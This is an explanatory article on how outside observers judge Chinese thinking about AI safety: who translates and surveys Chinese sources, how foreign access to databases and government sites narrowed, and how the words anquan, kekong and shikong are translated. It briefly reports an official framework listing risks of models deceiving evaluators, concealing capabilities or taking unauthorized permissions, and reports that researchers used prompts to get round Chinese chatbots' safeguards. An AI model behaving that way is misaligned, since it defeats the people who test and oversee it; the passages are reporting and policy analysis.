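# How Outside Observers Assess AI Safety Thinking in China

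## What observers want to know, and who does the observing

The field of AI safety deals with the accidents, misuse and loss of human control that could result from advanced AI systems. Chinese officials, scientists and companies have written more and more about these dangers since the late 2010s, mostly in Chinese and often in official documents with their own conventions. Foreign governments, researchers and companies try to judge whether China takes the risks seriously by reading translations and expert statements, counting research papers and testing Chinese AI models. The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", which makes almost any of these documents harder to interpret.

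Assessments of Chinese thinking on AI safety matter most in the United States, where proposals to put a new duty on AI companies, or to slow them down, often meet the reply that China does not care about AI safety and would take the lead. In *Nathan Goes to China*, a series of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from the summer of 2026, the host Nathan Labenz calls this the "but China" endpoint of policy discussions, though he thinks people use it less than they used to. Brian Tse phrased the same argument as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" in *Op-Ed: China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously*, an article for Time magazine. Both men think the argument is wrong. Neither is disinterested, since Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the American developer Anthropic sponsors Labenz's podcast. But the argument depends on a factual claim about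 China, which someone needs to be able to check. If the claim is false, there is one less objection to regulation, though any particular rule would still have to be judged on its merits.

People who follow China closely disagree about how seriously it takes AI risk. *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, an essay in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports two common claims. One is that China is "intrinsically less concerned", because the public is optimistic about technology and the Communist Party regards talk of doom as Western paranoia or a containment strategy. The other is that China is now "safety-pilled", a view that gains ground whenever Xi Jinping gives a speech about controlling AI. The essay finds evidence for both but argues that the real constraint is money, because independent safety work in China has almost no funding. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,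 called in September 2026 for American laboratories to pace the development of the most advanced AI, the state newspaper China Daily dismissed the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". In *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, head of technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, warns against mistaking that response for indifference. She thinks Beijing accepts that AI is risky, is planning a good deal of regulation, and rejects only the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

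### Said, believed, ordered and done

Observers disagree partly because they are measuring different things. An observer may want to know what people in China say about AI risk, what they believe, what the state orders, or what developers and agencies do. Evidence about one of these is often weak evidence about the others.

Statements are the easiest to collect. They include leaders' speeches, company pledges, open letters and the many official documents that make nonbinding recommendations. Xi's July 2026 address to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which called for keeping AI under human control, is one example.

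Observers have to infer what Chinese experts believe, usually from their statements. The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* considers whether the experts' warnings are a performance. Its author finds it plausible that some scientists speak up partly to be counted among the world's far-sighted technologists, but doubts that they are performing for foreigners, since most of the statements are in Chinese and many come from speeches to entirely Chinese audiences.

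In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Kwan Yee Ng arranges Chinese policy on a scale from binding regulations to voluntary standards. The binding rules require developers to enter their models in a government algorithm registry and carry out a safety self-assessment. Ng said that regulators had so far used these tools mainly for social stability and data security. They could also use them to address other dangers, for instance by requiring developers to assess whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Observers can therefore say plainly that China regulates AI, but they would have to heavily qualify any claim that it regulates the risks that most worry Western safety researchers.

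Developers run tests, build safeguards and hold back releases, but much of this happens out of public view. Alex Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States has no comprehensive federal disclosure requirement either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published accounts of incidents with their own systems.

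The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It could match published safety results to only 31 of the models, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had results available by launch. China's latest AI Safety Governance Framework, an official but non-binding document, lists dangers such as models that deceive their evaluators, conceal capabilities or acquire system permissions without authorization. SemiAnalysis found no mandatory duties in it tied to a model's capabilities. So an official body has described the risks in some detail, but the state has not ordered developers to test for them, and developers seldom publish test results. The beliefs of the officials and engineers involved remain unknown.

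The 3.6% figure, however, counts only published tests, and companies may have run others privately. It also weights minor releases the same as major ones. Labenz counts by company instead and reports that five of ten publish safety evaluations. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6% is not evidence that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones.

### The Chinese bodies behind the texts

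A few institutions produce most of the documents that outsiders read. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that AI services must satisfy before public launch. According to The Cognitive Revolution, companies deal with it weekly and sometimes daily. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts voluntary standards and publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also tests models. The government-backed Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and develops the InternLM models. The companies whose releases and pledges attract the most attention are Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. University groups, notably at Tsinghua, Peking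 and Fudan, write much of the technical research.

Only some of what these bodies issue is binding. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a binding regulation on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. A TC260 framework is not binding, though it may foreshadow later standards. CAICT also tests companies' models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* covers a round in which companies could register their models for assessment in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results.

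They also share people. Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Lab, chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards, which ChinaTalk calls arguably the most consequential AI safety body in the country. Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. According to ChinaTalk, it has no budget or staff of its own. It is a network of people already employed at Tsinghua, CAICT, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and elsewhere. Carnegie Endowment (2025) researchers instead emphasize the standing of its leading figures, including former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. Both descriptions can be true, since a body can have influential members and very little capacity. Because of this overlap, similar language from Shanghai AI Lab, TC260 and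 CnAISDA may reflect the views of one circle of people rather than three independent signs of concern.

### The outside observers

The observers differ mainly in what they produce. The most basic product is a full translation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University publishes these in English for Chinese policy documents. Its translation of the 2016 *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* links to the Chinese original and an archived copy, so a reader with some Chinese can check the wording. DigiChina, now at Stanford University, combines translations with specialist commentary.

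ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, is more selective. Ding translates all or part of Chinese-language articles and reports and adds his own comments. His issue *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, for example, focuses on a long report's key takeaways. Readers sometimes choose what he translates next from a list in the previous issue. As a result, he translates material that no government office would think to commission, and the selection follows the interests of an English-speaking audience.

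Policy analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington, the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin and Trivium China start from such texts and ask what they reveal about institutions and intentions. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, is more of a critic and sometimes disagrees with the analysts. Its *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) responds to Scott Singer of Carnegie, who had found in a safety pledge by Chinese developers a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking on safeguards against catastrophic risk. China Media Project called his piece well researched and agreed that a consensus was worth hoping for, but warned that the search for common ground should not obscure how China views AI and its strategic importance. Both sides had the pledge in English and Chinese, but they differed over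 how much of the surrounding politics a reader should consider when interpreting it.

China Media Project has also tested models. For *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, its staff used prompts to try to get around Chinese chatbots' safeguards, and asked why a country with so much AI regulation trails on a basic safety measure. Colville, who covered AI for the project for two years, later moved to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). In July 2026 he started a newsletter there based on primary sources, and its first issue was *AI Under Heaven—01*. The field is so small that one person's move can change where a line of work is published, and many readers abroad depend on the same few intermediaries.

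Some observers publish regular surveys that try to cover the whole subject. The China AI Bulletin, a fortnightly digest, follows laboratory releases, safety papers, domestic and international governance, and export controls. Its publisher, Safe AI Forum, is an American non-profit that promotes international cooperation on extreme AI risks. In *Welcome to the China AI Bulletin*, it explains that discussions of coordination often proceed from an "incomplete or outdated picture" of China. Concordia AI publishes the most extensive surveys. It is based in Beijing, which gives it access to Chinese experts and events that few foreign institutes can match. But it also has to keep working in China, and its chief executive publicly argues for one side of the question that its reports help to answer.

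### From a translated plan to a regular survey

The English-language literature took shape around the national AI plan that China's State Council released on 20 July 2017, which set goals up to 2030. Within two weeks, four specialists, Rogier Creemers, Graham Webster, Paul Triolo and Elsa Kania, had translated all of it into English. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan is mostly about research, industry and national strength, but it includes an undertaking to "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI". Foreign readers could learn from it in 2017 that safety was part of Chinese AI policy, but little about what "safety" covered. The first version of the translation used "Next Generation" in the plan's title, and Webster changed it to "New Generation" in October 2018 to match DigiChina's other work.

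DigiChina began at New America, a Washington think tank, which later brought in Stanford as a university partner. In June 2018 the Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative granted the project $250,000 because, it said, international discussions of Chinese AI policy "frequently take place in a vacuum". Concordia AI's first *State of AI Safety in China* report, about 160 pages long, gave a similar reason for its publication in October 2023, saying that international understanding of Chinese thinking and action on AI safety remained limited. The report's early readership suggests that the gap was real, although funders and publishers of such work have an interest in describing one. Tse passed the report to other participants at the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, and Concordia briefed more than a dozen organisations on it, including the Brookings Institution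 and Google DeepMind.

The second edition, *The State of AI Safety in China*, came out in May 2024 as 107 slides with a public database of research papers behind it. It also tightened the definition of a key safety research group, which now needed a senior researcher with at least three recent papers on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and some specialised models with dangerous abilities. As a result, the number of groups fell from 13 to 11, although the report judged that interest in the subject was growing. Changes like this can make comparisons between editions misleading.

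Another edition followed in 2025, and the latest appeared on 14 July 2026, three days before the World AI Conference opened. It covers July 2025 to June 2026 and has an interactive companion website. Concordia AI also publishes the *AI Safety in China* newsletter, which tracks policy and research and ran several briefs in September and October 2026. The organisation has also begun testing models itself through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform.

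The first report combined six kinds of evidence, which address different parts of the question. The 2024 edition kept the same six in a different order.

| Kind of evidence | Typical material | What it mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic governance | Regulations, standards, ethics-review rules, expert drafts of an AI law | What the state orders or recommends |
| International governance | Summit declarations, UN resolutions, official and unofficial dialogues | What China says to other governments |
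| Technical research | Papers and preprints from Chinese groups | What researchers do |
| Expert views | Speeches, articles, signatures on open letters | What experts say, and indirectly what they believe |
| Company practice | Ethics principles, pledges, published safety measures | What companies say, and part of what they do |
| Public opinion | Surveys | What the public believes |

There is much more evidence for some rows than for others. For public opinion, the 2023 authors had only old surveys with few participants and imprecise questions, from which they drew only the weak conclusion that people generally expected AI to do more good than harm. For company practice, they found that the tests developers reported dealt mostly with truthfulness and toxic content, and they had little evidence about dangerous capabilities.

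The scope is narrower than the title may suggest. In 2024 Concordia left out lethal autonomous weapons to concentrate on non-military risks. It also left out the protection of AI systems against theft and attack, except where that overlapped with safety. A government that wants to know how the Chinese military thinks about AI accidents will need other sources.

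## Which sources can be reached from abroad and which cannot

Concordia AI compiles its surveys in Beijing, but most of the other observers work from abroad. Research papers are the easiest source for them to reach. Chinese groups post much of their technical work, usually written in English, on arXiv, a free online archive for papers that may not yet have passed peer review. Binding rules are also public, since companies could not otherwise comply with them, but most appear only in Chinese. Outsiders cannot see the internal discussions in which officials decide on the rules.

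| Source | Access from abroad | What a foreign reader still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on arXiv | Free, mostly in English | Work published only in Chinese or kept inside a company |
| Official texts with an official English version | Free, but few in number | Nuances that differ between the two versions |
| Official texts in Chinese only | Usually open on national websites, less reliably on local ones | A translation, unless CSET, DigiChina or someone else makes one |
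| Draft standards | Public during a comment period, in Chinese | The comments that companies and agencies submit, and the reasons for later changes |
| WeChat posts | Open to anyone with the link, but hard to search from outside the app | Deleted posts and private group chats |
| Conference talks | Partly online | Talks that nobody recorded or wrote up |
| Politburo sessions | Official summaries only | The discussion itself |
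| Internal deliberation | None | Drafts, disputes between agencies, classified assessments |

Foreigners cannot open accounts on some Chinese apps. Registration may require a Chinese phone number, a government ID or a face scan, according to MERICS research quoted in ChinaFile's *The Locknet Leaks Out*. Open Technology Fund's *Blocked by Numbers* (2024) suggests that Beijing may care more about shielding domestic debate from outside opinion than about using the platforms to influence foreigners. Observers of AI safety therefore miss a good deal of informal argument that would help them judge how many people share the official concern.

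Secrecy at the top is much older than these barriers. For example, the trade consultant Nigel Cory claimed in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that there has never been a public report of any meeting of the party commission through which Xi oversees the CAC.

### How access narrowed in 2022 and 2023

On 1 September 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began to apply rules that require companies to get a government security assessment before sending large amounts of personal data, or anything that counts as "important data", out of the country. According to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed people who had consulted with Chinese authorities, the CAC told data providers in March 2023 to restrict overseas access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and official yearbooks. *China's Data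 Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) quotes the report at length.

Scholars felt the change most at the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), an academic database estimated to hold more than 90% of scholarly work published in China. On 1 April 2023, CNKI suspended foreign subscribers' full-text downloads of dissertations, conference proceedings, patents and statistics, according to *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) from the Council on East Asian Libraries. The main journal database stayed open, although some articles had disappeared because of a separate copyright problem. The librarians who signed the statement also objected that CNKI was deleting the index entries for removed material, so researchers could not find out that a missing thesis had ever existed.

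Foreign sources gave different explanations for the restrictions. Kyoto University Library's *Suspension of the use of Chinese Doctoral and Master Dissertation* (2023) cited the data-export rules. The University of California's library service described a government audit of CNKI, and Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* (2023) pointed to an apparent directive from the security services. These accounts may describe the same event, with some sources closer to it than others.

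Commercial databases also restricted access from abroad. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* found in July 2023 that the corporate registry Qichacha was asking users for a Chinese phone number and that its competitor Tianyancha opened only from an internet address in mainland China. Overseas users of Wind, a leading provider of financial data, also reported losing access. An observer would normally start with a corporate registry to find out who owns an AI developer or whether a safety institute is a separate legal body.

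The Journal's sources said that American think-tank reports, including research on Chinese AI, had prompted the part of the campaign aimed at overseas database access. They named work by CSET and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. One CSET paper, *Silicon Twist*, had used procurement records to study how the Chinese military obtains advanced chips. The sources also mentioned 2019 congressional testimony by Elsa Kania, one of the translators of the 2017 AI plan, on how each branch of the Chinese military was approaching AI. CSET confirmed only that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March, and called the disruption dismaying.

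The reported motive is plausible but can only be part of the explanation. The data-export rules rest on laws passed in 2021, before *Silicon Twist* came out, so the reports could at most have influenced how the CAC used powers it already had. Chinese officials had also worried for years about what foreigners could learn by combining harmless pieces of public information. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) cites a 2018 analysis making this argument on the website of China's state secrets administration, and a 2022 State Council document that calls for preventing leaks through "data aggregation".

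### Interviews and fieldwork

Conversations can make up for some missing documents, but two laws have made them riskier. The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since 1 July 2023, covers the illicit provision of documents, data and other materials related to national security and interests, but does not define the limits of national security. The revised State Secrets Law, in force since 1 May 2024, added a category of "work secrets", meaning information that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, told The China Project that even publicly available information could be a violation under the espionage law.

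The wording could easily cover an interview about AI safety. An official who explains why two agencies disagreed over a draft standard might be disclosing a work secret. An engineer who describes unpublished tests of a model's hacking ability might be handing over data related to national security. These examples are interpretations of the law rather than reported cases, but an interviewee has to consider them before answering. *Conditional Access and Epistemic Resilience in European China Studies* (Messingschlager, 2026) argues that broad categories and discretionary enforcement lead people to restrict themselves, and that the risk falls mainly on Chinese interviewees, local partners and junior researchers. A foreign professor may lose a visa, but an interviewee who stays in China remains subject to its laws.

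It is hard to measure how much has changed because of the laws. Police raided the Beijing office of the American due-diligence firm Mintz Group in March 2023, before either revision took effect. The best-known survey of China scholars' experiences of repression, which Messingschlager cites, found them "rare but real", though it dates from 2020. Foreign researchers also faced political barriers before the revisions, such as China's 2021 counter-sanctions against European bodies, which affected MERICS.

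AI safety is probably an easier subject than most for foreigners to research in China. Chinese institutions invite them to discuss it at the World AI Conference and in other dialogues. By contrast, *State of Sensitivity*, an essay on fieldwork, describes interviews with ethnic-minority entrepreneurs in Xinjiang, like those done in the late 2000s, as almost unimaginable now. But being invited to a conference does not give foreigners access to decision-makers. Sinocities' *You Don't Understand China* recounts a scholar's failed attempt to reach the planners of Xiong'an, a new city closely associated with Xi, through contacts at Tsinghua University. Many foreigners who want to talk about AI governance also start at Tsinghua.

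Survey questions may also be screened. *Navigating Through The Fog* (Ollier-Malaterre, Szwajnoch and colleagues, 2025) includes an account by Fan Liang, who studies digital media at Duke Kunshan University. A survey firm and a government department screened one of his questionnaires and recommended changes to three questions about trust in the central government. His team then dropped those questions. A poll on whether people trust the state to control AI could meet the same objection, and readers of the published results would not know what was missing.

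### Where access stands in 2026

Some of the databases that closed to foreign readers in 2023 have reopened. CNKI began restoring its suspended databases in mid-March 2024, and by April theses, conference proceedings, legal materials and Chinese standards were available again, according to *Access to Certain CNKI Content Types Restored* (2024), a notice from CNKI's foreign distributor, East View. California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024) confirms the return of theses, census data and yearbooks, but says that some journal articles were still missing while CNKI reviewed their copyright. *No More Losing Access* (2024), by the university librarians Seufert and He, also reports copyright takedowns at the e-book service Duxiu. Articles from 2023 that describe CNKI as closed to foreigners are therefore out of date, but the suspension showed that even paid access can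 be withdrawn with two weeks' notice.

The CAC relaxed the data export rules in March 2024, raising the threshold at which personal data triggers a compulsory security assessment from 100,000 people to one million. However, the exemptions do not cover "important data", and Cory notes that the national definition is still too vague for a company to know in advance what it includes. A database provider that is unsure whether its data counts has good reason to block foreign users. In November 2025, Aiqicha, a corporate registry run by Baidu, still displayed a notice that it did not support access from outside the mainland.

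Government websites are now a bigger problem than academic databases. In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 official sites in a national register through home internet connections in 14 places, trying each site up to three times. Of these sites, 91.3% loaded from Shanghai, 66.4% from Hong Kong and 64.9% from Taiwan. In the other locations, the share ranged from 46.7% in the Netherlands to 49.7% in South Africa.

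Most of these failures do not look deliberate. About 39% of sites timed out when visited from the United States, which Brussee attributes largely to poor network connections deep inside China. The time-outs cluster in remote prefectures, whereas a planned restriction would more likely start at the centre. Another 8.3%, or 1,125 sites, clearly blocked foreign visitors. Some of the sites that timed out probably block them too, so Brussee estimates that the total blocking them is probably about 10%. An earlier think-tank test found 26% of government sites unavailable, but its sample was small and unsystematic, so the two results do not establish a trend.

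No public Chinese document orders this blocking. Brussee thinks local officials adopt it on their own, because a leak can make them fail the annual inspection of government websites and nobody checks whether the sites load abroad. He acknowledges that the evidence for this is circumstantial. Some blocks have been temporary. The National People's Congress blocked access to its site from most of the outside world for three days in May 2024, and Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. American government and military sites also block users in mainland China and Hong Kong.

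National bodies write most of the important texts on AI safety, and their websites are easier to reach from abroad than those of provinces and cities, which also make AI policy. Anhui, whose capital Hefei is home to the AI company iFlytek, has consistently blocked foreign web visitors since October 2022. Some departments of the Beijing city government also block them, as does the Chinese-language site of the Supreme People's Court, where an observer might look for guidance on liability for AI systems.

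Further closures may have followed. *China's 'Reverse Firewall'* (Li, 2026) reported in June that the websites of the Central Party School and three ministries had become unreachable from many countries. Li writes for The Epoch Times, an outlet strongly hostile to the Communist Party, and no independent test has confirmed the report. None of the three ministries leads on AI, but the Party School trains senior officials, and its publications are a standard source for tracking changes in official language.

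### Whether unequal access tilts the picture

A common worry is that this pattern leaves outsiders hearing mostly from scientists who write in English. On this account, technical papers stay open because their authors want foreign readers, while policy discussion is closing because the state distrusts such readers. The scientists know the Western safety literature and may worry more about losing control of AI than the officials and engineers whom nobody abroad hears. An observer who treated these scientists as typical would overestimate China's concern and its agreement with the West.

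The restrictions cut off foreign access to Chinese-language material on CNKI, but none of them applied to arXiv. Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku told Times Higher Education that CNKI may be the only place to find good scholars at obscure provincial institutions. William Hurst of Cambridge feared that wider restrictions would put more pressure on Chinese academics to publish abroad, which would tilt what outsiders read further toward work published abroad. The effect is probably small in technical AI research, because the leading groups at Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan already publish in English. It should be larger in law, ethics and public administration, where scholars write mainly for Chinese readers and where much of the argument about regulation takes place.

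Policy deliberation in China was never open, so it is inaccurate to say that it is closing. The restrictions since 2022 have mostly removed material around it, such as procurement records, company registrations, local documents and frank interviews. Final rules still come out, and as Schneider and Zhang point out, the party and state have to inform a broad domestic audience to govern. Most of the bias in the available sources therefore existed before 2022, and the newer restrictions have made it harder to correct.

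Availability also depends on a policy's subject. Messingschlager cites an earlier study in which Brussee found that only about 80% of links to Chinese policy documents still worked after two years, and that transparency varied with whether a policy concerned daily life or national security. AI safety includes both kinds of policy. A rule on chatbot companions for minors is likely to stay online, while a document on AI in intelligence work may never have been posted. Someone relying on an archive of Chinese AI policy built from online documents could therefore conclude that officials think mainly about consumer protection.

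The weakest step is the conclusion that outsiders overestimate concern. Suppose that 100 people shape Chinese policy on AI safety, that outsiders can hear 20 of them, and that 15 of the 20 express serious worry. The observed share is 75%, but the true share could be anywhere from 15%, if none of the other 80 is worried, to 95%, if all of them are. Unequal access makes the 75% unreliable, but observers cannot infer from it whether the figure is too high or too low. Officials with access to classified assessments of cyberattacks or biological weapons might be more alarmed than the scientists.

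Concern also appears in the experts' warnings to Chinese audiences and in the AI Safety Governance Framework, not only in what scientists write in English. The same closures can also lead foreign observers to underestimate that concern. Tessa Baker of CSET told The China Project that losing data could lead to "exaggerated perceptions" of China's technical advances, based on hearsay and anecdotes. An American official who believes that China is further ahead than it is, and cannot see any internal debate about safety, may well conclude that China is racing without restraint.

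### Workarounds and their limits

Saving a copy is the simplest precaution. The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, preserves many official sites. A copy also shows whether a text has changed. After a 2022 United Nations report on Xinjiang drew on Chinese government websites, authorities took several of the sources down and reposted them without the sensitive passages, according to Brussee. But an archive holds only pages that someone saved or that its software could reach. Brussee could use the Wayback Machine to date Anhui's block on foreign visitors because the block also stopped the archive.

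Observers abroad can get some of the rest from mirrors and resold copies. Official documents often reappear on news sites and law-firm pages, and vendors on the shopping platform Taobao sell material from restricted databases. Buyers have to trust that the text is complete and unaltered. They also need to know what to ask for, which is difficult when the index entry is gone too. Resellers follow demand, so a popular statistical yearbook is easy to find, but a provincial university's thesis on AI accidents may not be.

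A virtual private network (VPN) can make a foreign computer appear to be in China. Most established services no longer have servers there, because the authorities have cracked down on unlicensed VPNs, and Brussee warns that the services made for Chinese people living abroad may not be secure or reliable. A VPN also doesn't help when a site requires a Chinese phone number to register.

Contacts in China can send a document or explain its background. Vilma Seeberg of Kent State University expected that if CNKI restricted access further, scholars would have to go back to asking contacts "to take risks to send us the data". Contacts also decide what to send. Someone at Tsinghua or Concordia AI will know more about the safety community than about the Ministry of Public Security, so relying on contacts can worsen the bias towards scientists that an observer is trying to correct.

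Visitors can attend talks that never go online, hear the audience's questions and talk to people afterwards. Taylor Loeb of Trivium China told The China Project that online research would never match work on the ground. But conference speakers prepare their remarks with the foreigners in mind, and the people who approach a foreign visitor tend to speak English and be interested in international cooperation. *Rebooting Qualitative Research in China*, an essay on fieldwork after the pandemic, says that concern about surveillance makes it harder to know whether people are saying what they believe.

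Messingschlager proposes that researchers publish short statements of which sources they could and could not reach, and how this shaped their evidence. Researchers reporting on Chinese AI safety, for example, might state that they read national rules and English-language papers, could not open most provincial websites, and interviewed nobody at a regulator. Readers could then tell whether the researchers found that regulators were unconcerned or had not heard from any.

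## Translating the words for safety and control

Three words cause most of the difficulty in translating Chinese texts on AI: *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security"; *kekong* (可控), "controllable"; and *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". A translator who picks the wrong sense can make a text about censorship or chip supplies look like a warning about AI escaping human control, or the reverse.

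### One word for several kinds of protection

A Chinese official could use the word *anquan* for three problems that an English speaker would probably describe with different words. The English speaker would probably call it a safety failure if a Chinese company's hospital chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, a security breach if a thief copied the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and a censorship problem if the chatbot answered a patient's question about a banned political subject.

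The political sense has had the most influence on binding rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires providers to carry out *anquan* evaluations, which focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Someone who sees only the translation "safety evaluation" might think it tests whether the model helps to build weapons.

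The two senses often appear together. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI *anquan* governance, uses the word five times in one sentence. The sentence compares AI *anquan* with the older fields of network *anquan* and data *anquan*, then adds that *anquan* defences are still immature and *anquan* testing is getting harder. The word clearly means "security" when applied to networks and data, but the other three uses could mean either "safety" or "security".

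Sometimes neither English word is right because the writer means several things at once. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, wrote in a commentary for the CAC that the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 guards the bottom line of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival (reported in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily). Analysts could quote Wang to support either the view that Beijing treats AI safety as a branch of state security or the view that it fears for humanity.

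### How translators choose

Concordia AI's 2024 survey, *The State of AI Safety in China*, defines AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences, such as accidents and misuse. It defines AI security as preventing attacks on AI systems, and mostly leaves that subject out. Where the Chinese is ambiguous, it uses "AI safety/security". Some subjects fit both definitions, such as using AI to develop biological weapons and a model's ability to withstand inputs designed to make it fail.

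This convention shows readers where the translator was unsure, but someone still has to decide which cases are ambiguous. Concordia's newsletter, AI Safety in China, uses "AI security" for a group of national standards that deal with current harms rather than frontier risks. One of these standards is available in English as the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). CSET's translation of the full title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology". The Chinese title contains *anquan* twice, and CSET translated it once as part of "cybersecurity" and once as "safety". Both choices are sensible, but a reader who first saw the standards described as "AI security" and then as "Basic Safety Requirements" could easily take them for two separate efforts.

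Jeffrey Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, uses the double form much more freely. Its list of the tests that CAICT offers companies includes "AI internal safety/security", "AI application safety/security" and "AI-empowered safety/security capabilities". The last seems to be about using AI for security work, so plain "security" would probably have been clearer. The double form avoids false precision, but readers have to work out which meaning applies, and those who don't read Chinese have little to help them decide.

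Official translations switch between "safety" and "security", sometimes from one sentence to the next. At CnAISDA's launch in Paris, its backers presented a document in English and Chinese, which Singer and colleagues reprint. Its fifth proposal is that governments improve "AI safety" and establish "AI security research networks". The Chinese version uses *anquan* for both. The English version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) also uses both words, in its principles for "AI safety governance" and in a call for equal emphasis on "development and security". A Chinese engineering journal translates *anquan zhili*, the Chinese for "safety governance" in that framework, as "security governance" in its English title for *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of large language models.

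Commenting on the official English version of Xi's July 2026 address, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that policy documents switch between the two translations "not always in a super logical way" (*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, 2026). Observers should therefore be slow to draw conclusions when an official translation uses "safety" rather than "security".

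Comparing English translations from different years is especially risky. In 2018 a session of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, called for AI to be 安全、可靠、可控, which DigiChina translated that year as "secure, reliable, and controllable". Xi used the same phrase at a second session on AI in April 2025. DigiChina then published a collection of comments on that session (Webster and Loke, *Forum*), in which two contributors connected to Concordia AI wrote "safe, reliable, and controllable". Someone comparing only the English might think the leadership had moved from security to safety. An editor's note in the collection gives both translations and warns that the right choice is "rarely perfect, and varies by context".

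### Controllable by whom, and out of whose control

"Controllable" is nearly always a fair translation of *kekong*, but the word does not specify who controls what. According to Sheehan, Chinese policy in the 2010s used it for a vague idea of state control over the AI stack (the chips, software and other components that AI systems depend on). Explicit concern about humans losing control of AI followed in the early 2020s. More recently, *kekong* has also appeared in discussions of industrial control, where the worry is whether AI-run equipment behaves as its operators intend. Sheehan gives this history in a footnote to what he calls a first-draft analysis. He bases it on his long reading of these texts and offers no count of documents to support it.

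If he is right, the promise of "safe, reliable, and controllable" development in the 2017 AI plan may have been about foreign suppliers, so it does not show that the plan's drafters were worried about AI escaping human control.

The older sense of *kekong* is still used alongside the newer ones. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi also called for an "independent and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*, 自主可控) system of AI hardware and software. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in Webster and Loke's collection, reads this as a direct response to American technology controls. DigiChina's note explains that *zizhu* means independence from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". The official account of the meeting therefore uses *kekong* twice, once about chips and software and once in the phrase about safe and reliable AI. An observer who took both as references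 to human control would count that concern twice.

CAICT uses "controllable" in a more ordinary sense in its model tests, where it seems to mean only that a risk is manageable. The agency sorted 15 models into four grades, which ChinAI translates as "controllable risk," then low, medium and high risk.

A longer phrase, 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control"), is much clearer than *kekong* because it names both the controller and the thing under control. This makes it much better evidence of concern about human control. Sheehan believes it first appeared in 2021, in a set of ethical norms from an expert committee that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. It then appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and in later documents, including Xi's 2026 speech.

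*Shikong* has a similar range of meanings. Sheehan lists state, human and industrial control, and mentions its use for AI-powered industrial systems going wrong, though he dates the senses only for *kekong*. In a text about factories, "loss of control" may mean a robot arm swinging the wrong way, but an AI safety specialist reading the phrase in English would more likely think of a system that resists being switched off.

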